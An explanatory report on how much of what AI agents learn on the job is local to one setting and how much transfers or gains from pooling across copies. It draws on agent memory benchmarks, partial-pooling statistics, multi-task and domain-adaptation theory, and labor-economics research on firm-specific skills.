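# How much of what an AI agent learns on the job is local, and how much transfers

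## What an agent learns at work, and what makes a lesson local

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, running commands, querying a database or writing to a colleague. It uses the result of each action to choose the next. Companies have begun giving agents ongoing jobs, such as looking after one codebase or answering questions about one database. In these jobs, an agent encounters many things that nobody told it beforehand. Researchers call the ability to improve from such experience continual learning.

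Unlike a new employee, an agent can run as thousands of copies at once. If each copy learns a different job, how much would it gain from what the others learned? Some people expect a lot. In a conference talk, *Intelligence + Continual Learning = Expertise*, Su (2026) proposed that agents specialized in private workplaces could feed what they learn back into one general model. Su is a professor at Ohio State University and heads a company that builds agents. But Su also described every company as having its own "local physics", the structures and constraints that determine what an action means there, and said that two companies running the same software may have configured it differently. Knowledge of one company's physics may therefore be of little use at another.

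In this report, a *setting* is where an agent works and learns, such as a codebase, a client, a database, a website or an organization. *Local knowledge* is true or useful in one setting, or a few like it, but useless or misleading in others. A *transferable skill* is something an agent learned in one setting that improves its performance in others. *Pooling* means sharing what each copy of an agent has learned with all the other copies.

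### What a model knows on its first day, and how it learns afterwards

A model starts a job with what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it responds. Much of this knowledge comes from public text. A current model knows the common programming languages, the vocabulary of bookkeeping, probably the published manuals of well-known software, and plenty of advice on how to work carefully. It does not know what a company has kept private, such as the layout of a database or the reason for an odd rule.

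The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. An assistant that seems to remember its user is looking up notes in a separate database, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer for general readers. Experience can still change what an agent does later in two ways.

One way an agent can learn is through retained text, also known as in-context learning. The software around the model saves something from past work (a full record of an attempt, a summary, or a one-line rule) and adds it to the text the model reads at the next task. The saved text takes effect immediately, and a person can read and correct it. But old and new notes must share the limited space the model can read at once, and each note takes computation every time the model reads it.

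The other route is a weight update, or further training of the model. People often train an adapter, a small set of weights added to the frozen original, instead of retraining the whole model. Lessons learned this way take up no space in the context window. But training takes more compute than saving a note, and it can overwrite old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, defines continual learning in nearly the same terms, as experience modifying the model's parameters, the stored state of the software around it, or both.

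Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, compared the routes on 109 tasks from four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. A fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, worked through each setting's tasks in sequence. The researchers scored it on each task before it could learn from that task, so only earlier tasks could help. Its average success rate across the four settings was 28.8% without any learning. Keeping past attempts as text raised this to 49.4% under the best rule for what to keep. The better of two methods for updating the weights reached 37.0% without retained text, and the best combination of both routes reached 51.6%.

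With the retained text, the agent almost stopped consulting the documentation on the app suite, which makes sense because it had already read it. On the database, it also began submitting answers without running a single query to test them. The same experience therefore gave the agent both useful knowledge of its environment and a worse habit. Adding reinforcement learning, which trains on the outcomes of the agent's own attempts, restored much of the checking.

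How an agent stores its lessons also affects how they can be pooled. Whoever manages a folder of notes can share some and withhold others. An adapter stores a month of work in one set of numbers, so there is no obvious way to share a good testing habit without also sharing the table names.

### A month on one company's billing code

Suppose an agent spends a month on the billing code of an online shop that takes payments through Stripe. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a similar scenario in *MemoSync* to illustrate a memory tool for programmers. Four of the lessons below, on integer cents, package managers, Stripe's amounts and recomputed totals, come from their scenario. The shop and the other seven lessons, including the quirk about duplicate notices, are invented.

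| What the agent learned | Where else it holds |
|---|---|
| Invoices are in a table called `bil_inv_2`; the table called `invoices` is a dead copy | Nowhere outside this database, and here only until someone renames the table |
| The code stores prices as integer cents, never as decimals | In any codebase that made the same choice; in one that stores dollars, following the rule puts prices out by a factor of 100 |
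| One programmer wants pnpm, never npm (two tools for installing packages) | In that programmer's other projects |
| The finance manager wants refund reports on one page, without charts | In whatever else the agent writes for that manager |
| The team releases nothing in the last two days of the month | In the team's other work; another billing team may have a similar freeze on other dates |
| Refunds over $500 need a second signature, except for customers on the old annual plan | Wherever this company handles refunds; other companies have other limits and other exceptions |
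| Stripe takes dollar amounts in cents already, so the code must not multiply by 100 again | At every firm that charges dollars through Stripe |
| The payment tool's test mode sometimes sends the same notice twice | At every firm that uses the tool, until the vendor fixes it |
| The server must work out an order's total itself and never trust the total that the customer's browser sends | In nearly any online shop |
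| When the books disagree with the bank, look first for refunds that landed on a different day | In billing and bookkeeping generally |
| Run a test that shows the fault, fix the fault, and run the same test again before submitting | In nearly all programming |

The list is invented, so we can't infer proportions from it. But most of its lessons hold somewhere else and hardly any hold everywhere, so asking whether a lesson is local or transferable is often the wrong question.

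A lesson can be local to one part of a setting, or to one period of its history, even when it looks more general. The test database in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) stores prices in integer cents for electronics and in dollars for the other product groups. An agent that has seen fifty prices in cents might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the whole database uses them. Halfway through the sequence of 40 questions, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, and part of what the agent has learned goes out of date.

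### The levels of locality

The lessons in the table apply at different levels. The manager's taste in reports is specific to a user, the release freeze to a team, the table name and the storage of prices to a codebase, and the refund rule to an organization. Stripe's handling of amounts is a fact about a software product. The advice on reconciling the books applies across a trade, and the testing habit applies across a trade broad enough to include most programmers.

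Programmers already sort an agent's memory in roughly this way. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 12 developers who use coding agents on several projects. Eight explicitly distinguished personal, project and session scopes, and the other four drew equivalent distinctions in other words. *Who Remembers What?* (Wang, Unal and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea more exact by defining a lesson's "generalization scope" as the largest set of user-agent pairs for which it is valid. The definition includes agents because some lessons concern an agent's quirks, such as a mistake that one model tends to make with a certain tool and another model does not.

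In a test with five synthetic users and seven agents, they also reassigned the memory entries tied to particular users or agents to different owners, leaving the common entries in place. Agents solved about as many tasks as before, but followed only 21–33% of a user's stated document preferences, compared with 76–95% with the right memory. The task knowledge was still useful after being moved to a new owner, but the preferences were useful only for the person who held them.

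*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) treats the levels as nested, with private memory inside organizational memory and organizational memory inside the memory of a whole community of agents. The billing example fits that picture only partly, because the programmer who insists on pnpm does so in several codebases, and Stripe runs in many organizations at once. Knowledge of a widely sold product is local to that product but useful to every firm that runs it. Su's point about configuration limits this somewhat. Stripe counts money the same way for all its dollar customers, but the settings one shop chose are specific to that shop.

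Programming languages and their libraries are like products in this respect. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that learned, while working for one user, that file operations in the programming language Dart already raise the right kind of error, so code should let that error through instead of defining a new one. A different agent, working for a different user, later got the same task and failed all three attempts without the lesson but passed all three with it. Because this is a single case on a repeated task, it shows that such a lesson can transfer between users and agents but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

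Lessons at the organization level have a smaller audience, but they are still worth sharing within it. If a company runs twenty copies of an agent and one learns the name of the invoice table, the other nineteen can use it without searching. "Local" therefore limits who should receive a lesson. Systems that can share a lesson only with "this user" or "everyone" handle this badly, because a team's knowledge is then available to either too few or too many. Wang and colleagues list this among the limits of their own design.

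The wording of a lesson also affects how general it is. In the scenario from Zhang and colleagues, the tool finds a rule from another project about recomputing an order's total before creating a Stripe payment. It removes the details specific to that project, leaving a general warning against trusting totals sent from the customer's side, and then rewrites the warning for the shop's own code. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that general wording helps lessons transfer between kinds of programming task. Insights written without file names transferred well, while detailed command logs often did harm.

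However, a lesson loses information when it is worded more generally. "Prices are integer cents" becomes "find out how this code stores money before you calculate with it", which is true everywhere but leaves the agent to look up an answer that the first version included.

### When a lesson is worth pooling

A lesson is worth passing to another copy of the agent if it holds in that copy's setting, the copy doesn't already know it, and the copy applies it correctly. All three conditions are necessary, and each fails often enough to matter.

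It is hard to tell from inside one setting whether a lesson holds elsewhere. An agent that has worked only at the shop would need to see a second company to know whether integer cents are a house rule or standard across the trade. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists as an open question how to identify which memories generalize and which are "hopelessly context-specific". People also misjudge what transfers. Ten of the 12 developers in the interviews described copying context documents between projects with little revision and then seeing the agent behave unexpectedly. The sample is small and self-reported, but the complaint is plausible. Rules with exceptions are especially risky to copy, because someone may carry over the refund limit without the clause about the old annual plan.

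The recipient may already have the lesson, either from training or from its own work. A reminder may still be useful, even for advice every copy has already seen, such as testing a fix before submitting it. The habits of the agent that skipped its database checks suggest that a model can have learned advice and still not follow it.

Shared experience helps an agent less when the agent has relevant experience of its own. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 simulated users doing tasks on recorded pages of real websites. The researchers varied the *coverage*, the share of a user's tasks for which that user's agent already had experience of the same website. At zero coverage, access to other users' experience added 4.10 percentage points to the rate of correct steps. At about 50% it added 1.30 points, and at about 99% it made practically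 no difference (−0.13). At zero coverage, the shared advice usually concerned the website the user was working on, so most of what these agents received from each other was local knowledge that applied to more than one user. An agent with some experience but not much could use partial pooling, a statistical method that weighs a setting's own data against the average over all settings.

Finally, the recipient can hold a correct lesson and misuse it. Hu and colleagues tested a version of their system that also showed each agent other people's preferences. It labelled each preference with its source, identified the current user and told the agent not to apply anyone else's. When the researchers audited failed outputs, they still found agents applying other users' preferences. The scenario in *MemoSync* is the simplest example. The agent's notes for the task include the rule about integer cents,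 but the agent charges 12.5 instead of 1250.

A lesson can be useful in places where it should not be shared. The shop's refund rule might be very useful to a competitor's agent, but the shop would not want that agent to have it. Wang and colleagues therefore give each lesson a disclosure boundary as well as a generalization scope, and share it only where both allow.

### Three gains

To measure how much of an agent's learning transfers, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks several times and change only the experience it starts with. For example, they might give it 100 tasks at a second company that has its own billing code. The numbers in this table are invented.

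| Experience the agent brings | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| A month at this company | 60 |
| A month at the first company | 46 |
| A month at this company, plus the first company's lessons | 62 |

The *local gain* is how much an agent's earlier experience in a setting raises its score there. If an agent scores 60 with that experience and the same agent scores 40 without it, the gain is 20 points. Asawa and colleagues define gain this way in their benchmark so that a strong model that learns nothing is not mistaken for a good learner. To compare different kinds of task, they also divide the gain by the room for improvement, which here gives 20 / (100 − 40), or one third.

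The *transfer gain* is how much experience from one setting changes the score in another, here 46 − 40 = 6 points. Kim and colleagues measure something close to this when they test an agent on one coding benchmark with memories only from other benchmarks. A negative gain is usually called *negative transfer*. For example, if the second company stores amounts in dollars and the agent keeps using cents, it might solve 37 tasks, for a transfer gain of −3.

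The *pooling increment* is how much shared experience adds for an agent that already has its own experience of the setting. Hu and colleagues report it as the score with shared memory minus the score with the user's own memory. In the invented case it is 62 − 60 = 2 points, which is smaller than the transfer gain because the agent has already learned some of the same things on its own. A copy on its first day would gain 6 points from shared experience, while a copy that has been in the job for a month would gain 2.

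Some published measures fall under more than one heading. *Use and Disuse* (2026) compares an agent that enters a new domain with its old memory to one that enters with an empty memory, and both keep learning as they work. Early in the sequence, the difference between them is a transfer gain. Later, when both agents know the new domain, it is closer to a pooling increment, and the reported score mixes the two.

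A local gain of 20 points may not come entirely from local knowledge, since the month may also have improved the agent's general habits. To separate the two, someone has to test the agent's experience at another company. Suppose the month at the first company raises the agent's score by 20 points there and by 6 at the second. Then roughly 6 of the 20 points look transferable and 14 look local. This assumes that the transferable part helps equally at both companies and that the rest does no harm at the second. If the rule about cents makes the agent fail three tasks there that it would otherwise have passed, the transferable part was worth 9 points, and a better filter would have recovered all 9.

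The choice of tasks matters just as much. Asawa and colleagues include a task in their benchmark only if it has hidden structure that a system cannot learn from general training. A high local gain on these tasks is evidence that a system can learn such structure, but it doesn't show how much of an ordinary job consists of it.

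## What statistical theory says pooling can add

Long before AI agents existed, statisticians needed separate estimates for many schools or hospitals, some with thousands of records and some with a handful. According to *hierarchical models*, a set of University of Toronto course notes, the two simple strategies are both bad. Pooling all the data ignores real differences between groups, while treating each group separately gives unreliable estimates for the small ones. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two, and in its simplest form it lets us calculate exactly how much other groups' data help and how quickly that benefit runs out.

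### A number that differs between companies

One lesson from the billing job was that when the books don't match the bank records, an agent should first look for refunds that the two record on different days. To use this lesson, the agent needs to know how long refunds usually take to reach the bank, which varies between companies. The typical delay at one company is θ, which has mean μ and variance τ² (the average squared distance from the mean) across all companies. Within one company, the delays of individual refunds vary around θ with variance σ². An agent that has seen n refunds there has n noisy observations of θ, and it needs the estimate of θ with the smallest expected squared error.

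If the agent uses only local data, it averages its n refunds. Averaging cancels some of the noise, so the expected squared error is σ²/n.

Suppose instead that the agent ignores its local data and uses the average over many other companies. With enough companies it can estimate μ almost exactly, but its own company's true value still differs from μ. The expected squared error is τ² however many refunds the agent sees.

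The agent can also combine the two, with weight w on its local average and 1 − w on μ. The noise in its refunds has nothing to do with how unusual the company is, so the two errors simply add:

error = w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

More weight on local data lets in more noise, and more weight on μ pulls the estimate towards what is normal elsewhere. The derivative with respect to w is zero at

w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

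and with that weight the error is

τ²σ² / (nτ² + σ²)

which is smaller than both σ²/n and τ².

Vasishth (2018), in *Hierarchical Linear Models*, describes the same compromise in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. Each source of information gets weight in proportion to its precision, and the precision of the combined estimate is the sum n/σ² + 1/τ². Each local observation adds 1/σ², and the average over other companies adds 1/τ² once. So everything the agent can get from the other companies adds as much precision as σ²/τ² observations of its own.

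Now let σ² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, in squared days, so refunds at one company typically differ by about a day and companies differ by about half a day. The average over other companies then carries as much information as four local refunds.

| Refunds seen locally (n) | Error, local data only | Error, average only | Error, combination | Reduction from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no estimate | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
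| 1 | 1.000 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 80% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 50% |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 25% |
| 36 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 10% |
| 96 | 0.0104 | 0.25 | 0.0100 | 4% |

At four refunds, local data and the average are equally good, and combining them halves the error. At 36 refunds, pooling barely helps, and an agent that relied on the average alone would have nine times the error of one that relied on its own records. Between those two rows, the local data grow by a factor of 9, while the pooling increment, measured here as a reduction in error, falls by a factor of 45, from 0.125 to about 0.003. The increment also fell as coverage rose among Hu and colleagues' simulated web users.

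How much the pooled average helps depends on the ratio σ²/τ². If companies hardly differ, with τ² = 0.01, the average provides as much information as 100 local refunds and still cuts the error by about three quarters at n = 36. If they differ a lot, with τ² = 4, it provides only as much as a quarter of one refund, and an agent could ignore it from the first day. The value of the same pool can therefore range from very high to almost nothing, depending on the kind of lesson.

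For estimating a single average, a small pool of companies provides most of the benefit of a large one. The calculation so far assumed that μ was known exactly, as if the pool were endless. With only 20 other companies and four refunds from each, the estimate of μ has an error of 0.025. An agent with four local refunds would then have a combined error of 0.131, compared with 0.125 with an endless pool. Twenty companies therefore provide about 95% of the possible benefit, and adding a thousand more could provide at most the remaining 5%. Rare lessons can require a much larger pool, since it may take a thousand companies to encounter one of them even once.

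These errors are also averages over companies, and even the best possible weighting causes negative transfer at some of them. With four refunds, the best weight is one half. At a company whose typical delay is a day from the mean, the pull towards μ adds more error than the lower noise removes, and the combined error is 0.31, compared with 0.25 from local data alone. If companies' typical delays follow a normal distribution, about one company in twelve is far enough from the mean to be worse off.

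### Learning many jobs at once

With refund delays, the agent already knew which number to estimate, but in a new job it often has to find out what is worth looking at. Jonathan Baxter, a researcher at the Australian National University, worked on this problem in the 1990s and later posted several of the papers online, so some carry much later dates. *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020) starts from the premise that a learner can generalize only if something restricts the range of answers it considers. Baxter calls this restriction the learner's bias. Experts usually supply it by hand, for example by choosing which features of the data the learner should use. Baxter asked when a learner could find a good bias for itself by working on many related tasks.

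His main example is a neural network with two parts. All the tasks share the lower layers, which turn the raw input into k useful features and contain W adjustable weights. Each task also has its own small output layer, which combines the k features into an answer. To learn n tasks, the network has to set roughly nk + W numbers, and the total number of examples it needs grows in proportion. Dividing by the number of tasks gives the examples needed per task:

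k + W/n

Here n is the number of tasks, whereas above it was the number of observations. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter 2011, first published in 2000) shows that, for a fixed accuracy and confidence, each task requires at most on the order of a + b/n examples. This is an upper bound, though people often quote it simply as a + b/n. The constant a is, up to a factor, the number of examples a learner would need if it already had the right features, and b measures the complexity of the feature sets it has to choose from. Adding tasks reduces b/n but not a.

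An upper bound alone does not rule out a better learner that gets below a. For networks whose features and answers are all yes or no, Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form, apart from a logarithmic factor. Any learning algorithm given fewer examples than this lower bound fails on some set of n tasks.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose k = 20 and W = 2,000, ignoring the constant factors. A learner with one task needs 2,020 examples. With 10 tasks it needs 220 per task, with 100 tasks 40, and with 1,000 tasks 22. The first hundred tasks bring nearly all the savings, and each task still needs at least 20 examples however many tasks there are.

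For an agent, the features are a bit like the things worth checking at any company, such as how the code stores amounts of money and who approves refunds. The output layer is like the answers at one particular company. An agent could learn what to check from other copies, but it would still have to find the answers at its own company.

It is hard to say how large b is for a current agent. Baxter points out that a learner that needs no feature map has W = 0, so the bound shows no advantage from learning many tasks together. A language model is closer to that case than the networks Baxter had in mind, because it has already been trained on a very large number of tasks. That training may cover part of b before the agent starts work, and the rest probably concerns things that companies keep private.

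The theory also describes typical new tasks, so a learned bias can still suit a particular company's task badly. Baxter bounds how often this happens. If the lowest error achievable with the learned features averages 5% across tasks, it can be 20% or more on at most a quarter of them.

### When no single rule fits two companies

Partial pooling treats the differences between settings as random scatter around a mean. But an agent moving a lesson from one company to another has a more specific problem, which is whether this rule, learned there, will work here. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound on how badly it can go. They call the setting where the learner got its rule the source and the setting where it applies the rule the target. For rules that give yes-or-no answers, and leaving out a term for sampling error that shrinks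 with more data,

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is how often the rule is wrong where the learner found it.

The divergence measures how much the inputs differ between the two settings, as far as the learner's rules can detect. For any two rules the learner might have chosen, one compares how often they disagree in the source with how often they disagree in the target. The divergence is twice the largest gap over all such pairs. Estimating it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more easily the classifier separates them, the greater the divergence.

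The remaining term, λ, depends on the right answers in each setting. It is the lowest combined error that any single available rule can achieve across the two settings. If λ is large, no available rule works well in both, so training on the source alone cannot be expected to produce a good rule for the target.

In an extreme case, an agent looks at a column of whole-number prices and decides whether to divide by 100 before showing them to a customer. The answer is always yes at the first company, which stores prices in cents, and always no at the second, which stores them in dollars. The agent's rule from the first company has a source error of 0, and the divergence is also 0 because the columns look the same at both companies. But for any given column, a rule that looks only at the column is right at one company and wrong at the other, so λ is 1. The bound on the rule's error at the second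 company is therefore 1, and the rule is wrong there every time.

In *Lecture 2*, a set of slides on transferring what a learner found in one dataset to another, Tian (2024) calls the two kinds of difference covariate shift, where the inputs differ, and posterior drift, where the same input calls for a different answer. An agent can notice covariate shift by looking at its inputs, but it can't notice posterior drift that way.

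Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. To estimate λ, the learner needs labelled examples from the target, meaning cases with known right answers. A learner with enough of these to estimate λ accurately would not need to borrow a rule. In their own experiments, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible. This was reasonable because they were classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using reviews of goods such as books and DVDs to help with reviews of clothing. The vocabulary varies by product, but praise means the same thing for all of them, so one rule could plausibly work throughout. Some workplace lessons also apply across settings, while others, like the cents rule, do not.

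They also worked out how to mix a small amount of target data with a large amount of source data, and their answer differs from partial pooling. In the refund example, the best weight on other companies' data keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, whereas in their analysis the weight on source data reaches zero once there is enough target data. With 1,601 as the measure of how flexible the learner's rules are and a total divergence of 0.715, both chosen to resemble the review data, the cutoff is about 3,130 target examples. By their bound, a learner with more than that does best to ignore the source data, even if the supply is infinite.

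The two analyses disagree because they treat the error from borrowed data differently. In partial pooling, the error added by relying on μ grows with the square of the weight, so a very small weight adds almost no error and still removes a little noise. Ben-David and colleagues consider the worst case, where the added error grows in proportion to the weight. Once there is enough local data, even a small weight then adds more error than it removes. Which analysis suits an agent depends on whether other companies differ from its own in no particular direction or all in the same direction. In practice the difference is small, because under both analyses an agent with plenty of local experience gains little or nothing from pooling. The cutoff of 3,130 from Ben-David and colleagues shouldn't be taken as a forecast for agents, because bounds of this kind are loose and they used theirs to show the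 shape of the error curve, not its height.

Having many sources helps if the learner can choose among them. Ben-David and colleagues extended the bound to several source domains and found that weighting the sources unevenly can work much better than weighting them equally, if some mixture of them resembles the target more closely than any single source does. A billing agent, for example, might give most weight to shops that use the same payment provider and ignore most of the pool.

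### Learning how companies differ

Column names can't be partially pooled because, unlike refund delays, they have no average. If one company keeps its live invoices in `bil_inv_2` and another in `ar_docs`, there is no name halfway between them to use as a starting guess, and sending either name to a third company would only confuse its agent. Even so, lessons of this kind may still have some value elsewhere.

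But an agent that has seen many databases knows something about how databases vary. It may have learned that the table with the plainest name is often an abandoned copy, and that the date of the last write is a better guide than the name. Suppose a new company has eight tables that might hold the invoices. An inexperienced agent that opens them in random order needs 4.5 tries on average. Suppose an experienced agent ranks them by signs it has learned elsewhere, and its first choice is right half the time, its second a quarter of the time, then an eighth, then a sixteenth, with the remaining sixteenth split evenly among the other four. (These probabilities are invented too.) It needs about 2 tries on average, less than half as many, even though no fact about any other company's tables was true here.

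In the Bayesian version of Baxter's theory of learning to learn, the learner starts with a vague idea of how tasks are distributed, refines it with each new task, and uses the result as its starting belief about the next one. The learner carries over a sense of which answers are likely, but it still needs local data to find the answer itself. Baxter (1997), in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Learning to Learn via Multiple Task Sampling*, concluded that sampling many tasks is highly advantageous when the learner knows little about the true distribution and a few dimensions are enough to describe it.

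Seeing more companies' databases helps a model less if it has already learned the usual naming habits from public code. If companies choose names with no pattern at all, even a million databases will not help it predict the names in the next one. Table layouts, release freezes and approval chains look fairly regular across companies, because the people who design them face similar problems and copy each other. Customer account numbers and the name of the person who handles tax questions don't follow a shared pattern.

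Some experimental support comes from long before language models, on a very different kind of task. Baxter describes work with Bartlett in which a neural network learned features from 400 Japanese characters. Those features were then good enough to classify about 2,600 characters that had not been used to learn them. Knowing what one character looks like doesn't directly help in recognizing another, so the benefit must have come from learning how characters in general differ. Learning the features also took far fewer tasks than the theory would suggest. Baxter's upper bound on the number of tasks needed grows with the number of weights in the feature map, which had several hundred thousand in this case. He took the gap as a sign that the bound may be very weak in practice.

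By the same logic, whether one rule can fit two companies depends on what information the rule can use. In the cents example, λ was 1 because the agent's rules could use only the price column. If the agent can also see a few receipts, the rule "compare a stored price with a receipt, then decide" works at both companies, and λ falls to nearly 0. This general rule requires an extra step at each company, which is part of Baxter's a.

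Savings of this kind come early. Once the agent has found the invoice table, knowing where such tables tend to be no longer helps with that question, unless a migration moves the table again. A researcher who tests agents only after a month on the job could therefore find a pooling increment near zero and miss that the agents with shared experience reached the same performance in a week. Detecting the difference would require comparing learning curves from the first task onwards.

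### Where the assumptions fail

Baxter's guarantees apply to new tasks from the same probability distribution as the old ones, and the refund example made the same assumption about companies. But companies don't join a vendor's pool at random. Early customers might be mostly software firms and online shops. Suppose a group of hospitals then signs up, and their refund delays vary as much as the shops' do but are a day longer on average. If the agents keep the weights that were right for shops, a hospital's agent with four refunds has an expected error of 0.375, compared with 0.25 from local data alone. After 36 refunds, its error is still slightly higher, at 0.035 compared with 0.028. Companies in a pool may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their trade. For example, twenty shops that hired the same consultant to set up their books provide less information than twenty that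 set up their books independently.

Knowing the level at which a lesson applies would help with this. If delays depend mostly on the bank, the variance between companies that use the same bank might be only 0.04, and their average would be as informative as 25 local refunds instead of 4. The pool would be smaller, but the earlier arithmetic suggests that twenty companies with the same bank would be plenty.

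A harder problem is that an agent with experience of only one company can't tell which lessons are local. In the model, it has no way to estimate τ², which the formula for w requires. A folder of notes mixes lessons with very different values of τ², and a system that shares them all with the same confidence will get many of them wrong. In this model, underestimating τ² does more harm than overestimating it, so an agent in doubt does better to treat a lesson as local. Suppose an agent with four local observations assumes τ² = 0.25. If the true value is 4, so that the lesson is much more local than the agent thinks, its error is 1.06, more than four times what it would have been without pooling. If the true value is 0.01, so that the lesson is nearly universal, the error is 0.065. That is well above the 0.01 it would have been with the right weight, but still far below the error from local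 data alone.

Change over time, by contrast, can make pooling more useful. The formulas weight all local observations equally, but older ones may stop being informative when a company changes its bank, its software or its rules. If only the last four refunds are still informative, the agent remains in the row of the table where pooling halves the error, however long it has been in the job. Pooling helps here only if the other companies' experience has stayed more relevant than the agent's own.

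Finally, in these models the learner's actions don't affect what data it gets. Baxter notes that his theory offers little insight into reinforcement learning, where they do. They also do for an agent at work, which decides whether to open a table or run a test query. If shared advice makes the agent confident enough to skip the check, n stops growing, and its error may stay close to the error of the average, even though learning from its own records could have made it much lower.

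## What people keep when they change employer

The theory shows how the value of pooling depends on how much companies differ, but not how much they differ in real jobs. Economists have studied a version of this question about human workers since the 1960s. When someone changes employer, some of what they learned in the old job stays useful and some becomes worthless. The loss should appear in their wages or, where that can be measured, in the quality of their work.

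### General and specific training

Human capital is what people know and can do, viewed as an investment that someone pays for and expects a return on. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished general from specific training, and most of this research uses that distinction. *General training* raises a worker's productivity in many firms. A doctor who trains at one hospital can use the same skills at others. *Specific training* raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere, and completely specific training has no value anywhere else. Becker counted what new employees learn about their organization as specific. He thought much on-the-job training was a mixture, which he treated as the sum of a completely general part and a completely specific part.

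Becker concluded that firms in competitive labor markets would not pay for general training, and that trainees would pay for it themselves by accepting lower wages while they learned. Suppose general training costs $5,000 and raises what a worker produces by $2,000 a year. Other firms will offer the worker up to $2,000 a year more, so the employer has to match them and never recovers its $5,000.

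If the training is specific, other firms have no reason to offer more, so the employer could pay the $5,000 and keep the whole $2,000 a year. But then the worker has no particular reason to stay, and if she leaves, the employer loses its investment. Becker expected the two sides to share the cost and the return. The worker might earn a little less at first and later earn $1,000 a year more than any other firm would pay her. He therefore predicted that workers with a lot of specific training would quit less often and firms would be slower to lay them off.

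Becker also recognized that some skills are useful at many firms but not all, much as an agent's lessons can be local to different degrees. Carpentry is useful mainly in construction, and training in French law is of little use in the United States. How specific a skill is also depends on who else is hiring. Becker pointed out that in an isolated company town, all training is specific to the employer because the workers have nowhere else to use it.

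### Do wages rise with years in one job?

If people learn a lot that is useful only to their employer, someone with ten years at a firm should earn more than a similar worker who has just arrived. Surveys do find this, but learning may not be the reason. People tend to stay in jobs that paid well from the start, and more productive people may change jobs less often. Abraham and Farber (1986), in *Job Duration, Seniority, and Earnings*, found that workers in long jobs earned more in every year of the job than workers in shorter ones. When they accounted for how long each job eventually lasted, most of the apparent effect of seniority on earnings disappeared.

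Seniority is also hard to separate from experience. Every year in a job adds a year of both, so a raise could come from either. Topel (1990), in *Specific Capital, Mobility, and Wages*, tried to separate them using the job histories of 1,540 American men from 1968 to 1983. His data came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same people over time.

Topel first measured how fast wages grew within jobs, which combines the effects of general experience and seniority with the employer. For a man starting his first job, the logarithm of the wage grew by 0.126 in a year, or roughly 13%. He then compared men who had started new jobs at different points in their careers. None of them had any seniority yet, so he attributed differences in their starting wages to general experience, which added 0.071 a year. Subtracting this from 0.126 leaves 0.055 for the first year with a particular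 employer. On these figures, about 43% of the first year's wage growth was local to the job.

Over ten years, Topel's estimated return to seniority added up to 0.246, or a wage about 28% higher. He considered this a lower bound. Men with more experience have had longer to find a job that suits them, so the estimated return to general experience in the second step probably includes some of the benefit of a good match.

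Altonji and Shakotko (1985), in *Do Wages Rise With Job Seniority?*, had used the same survey and found that seniority had only a small effect on wages. They relied on how seniority varied within each job, which is uncorrelated with any fixed advantage of the worker or the job, since good and bad workers both pass through year one, year two and so on. They concluded that general experience and job shopping, which means changing jobs to find a better one, explained most wage growth over a career.

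Topel replied that the earlier studies had underestimated wage growth within jobs, partly because the survey recorded seniority unreliably. Altonji and Williams (2005) traced the gap between his estimate and Altonji and Shakotko's to several of Topel's choices. He had paired wages with seniority from a different year, used another survey to remove the general trend in wages, and used a different estimation method. Their own estimate fell between the two, much closer to the lower one, and they thought it was still probably too high because of how all three studies measured wages.

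| Estimate | Effect of ten years' seniority on the log wage | Wage difference |
|---|---|---|
| Topel, ordinary regression | 0.300 | 35% |
| Topel, two-step method | 0.246 | 28% |
| Altonji and Williams | 0.11 | 12% |
| Altonji and Shakotko | 0.066 | 7% |

Economists still disagree about the size of this effect. *Labor Mobility and Wages* (Mincer and Jovanovic, 1979) estimates that roughly half of wage growth over a working life comes from general experience, a quarter from experience specific to a firm, and a quarter from moving between firms.

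Layoffs provide another kind of evidence, because the workers did not choose to leave. Topel looked at 4,367 men who had lost a job through a layoff or plant closing in the previous five years and had since found another. Those who had been in the old job for up to five years earned about 9% less a week in the new one. After six to ten years the loss was about 20%, and after more than 20 years it was about 36%. This pattern is what we would expect if people build up knowledge that only one employer can use. But the long jobs may simply have been better jobs, as Topel acknowledged. Altonji and Williams (1998), in *The Effects of Labor Market Experience, Job Seniority, and Job Mobility*, found that workers laid off after more than a year in a job lose a good match, which is a loss even if they keep everything they learned.

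Some of the loss is probably temporary. Topel estimates that the wage of a man with ten years of experience grows by 6.8% in the first year of a new job and by 2.6% in the tenth. Part of that early growth may come from learning how the new firm works.

### Local to the employer, or to the industry?

People who stay with one employer usually stay in one industry too, so a study that ignores industry can attribute to the employer knowledge that is useful throughout the industry. *Industry-Specific Capital and the Wage Profile* tested this on two American surveys, one covering 1979 to 1991 and the other, which Topel had used, covering 1981 to 1987. When the analysis included each worker's total experience in the industry, the return to seniority with an employer almost vanished under all three estimation methods. The remaining return varied by occupation and was negative in some. Neal (1995)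 and Kambourov and Manovskii (2009) also argued that much of the apparent effect of an employer came from the industry or the occupation.

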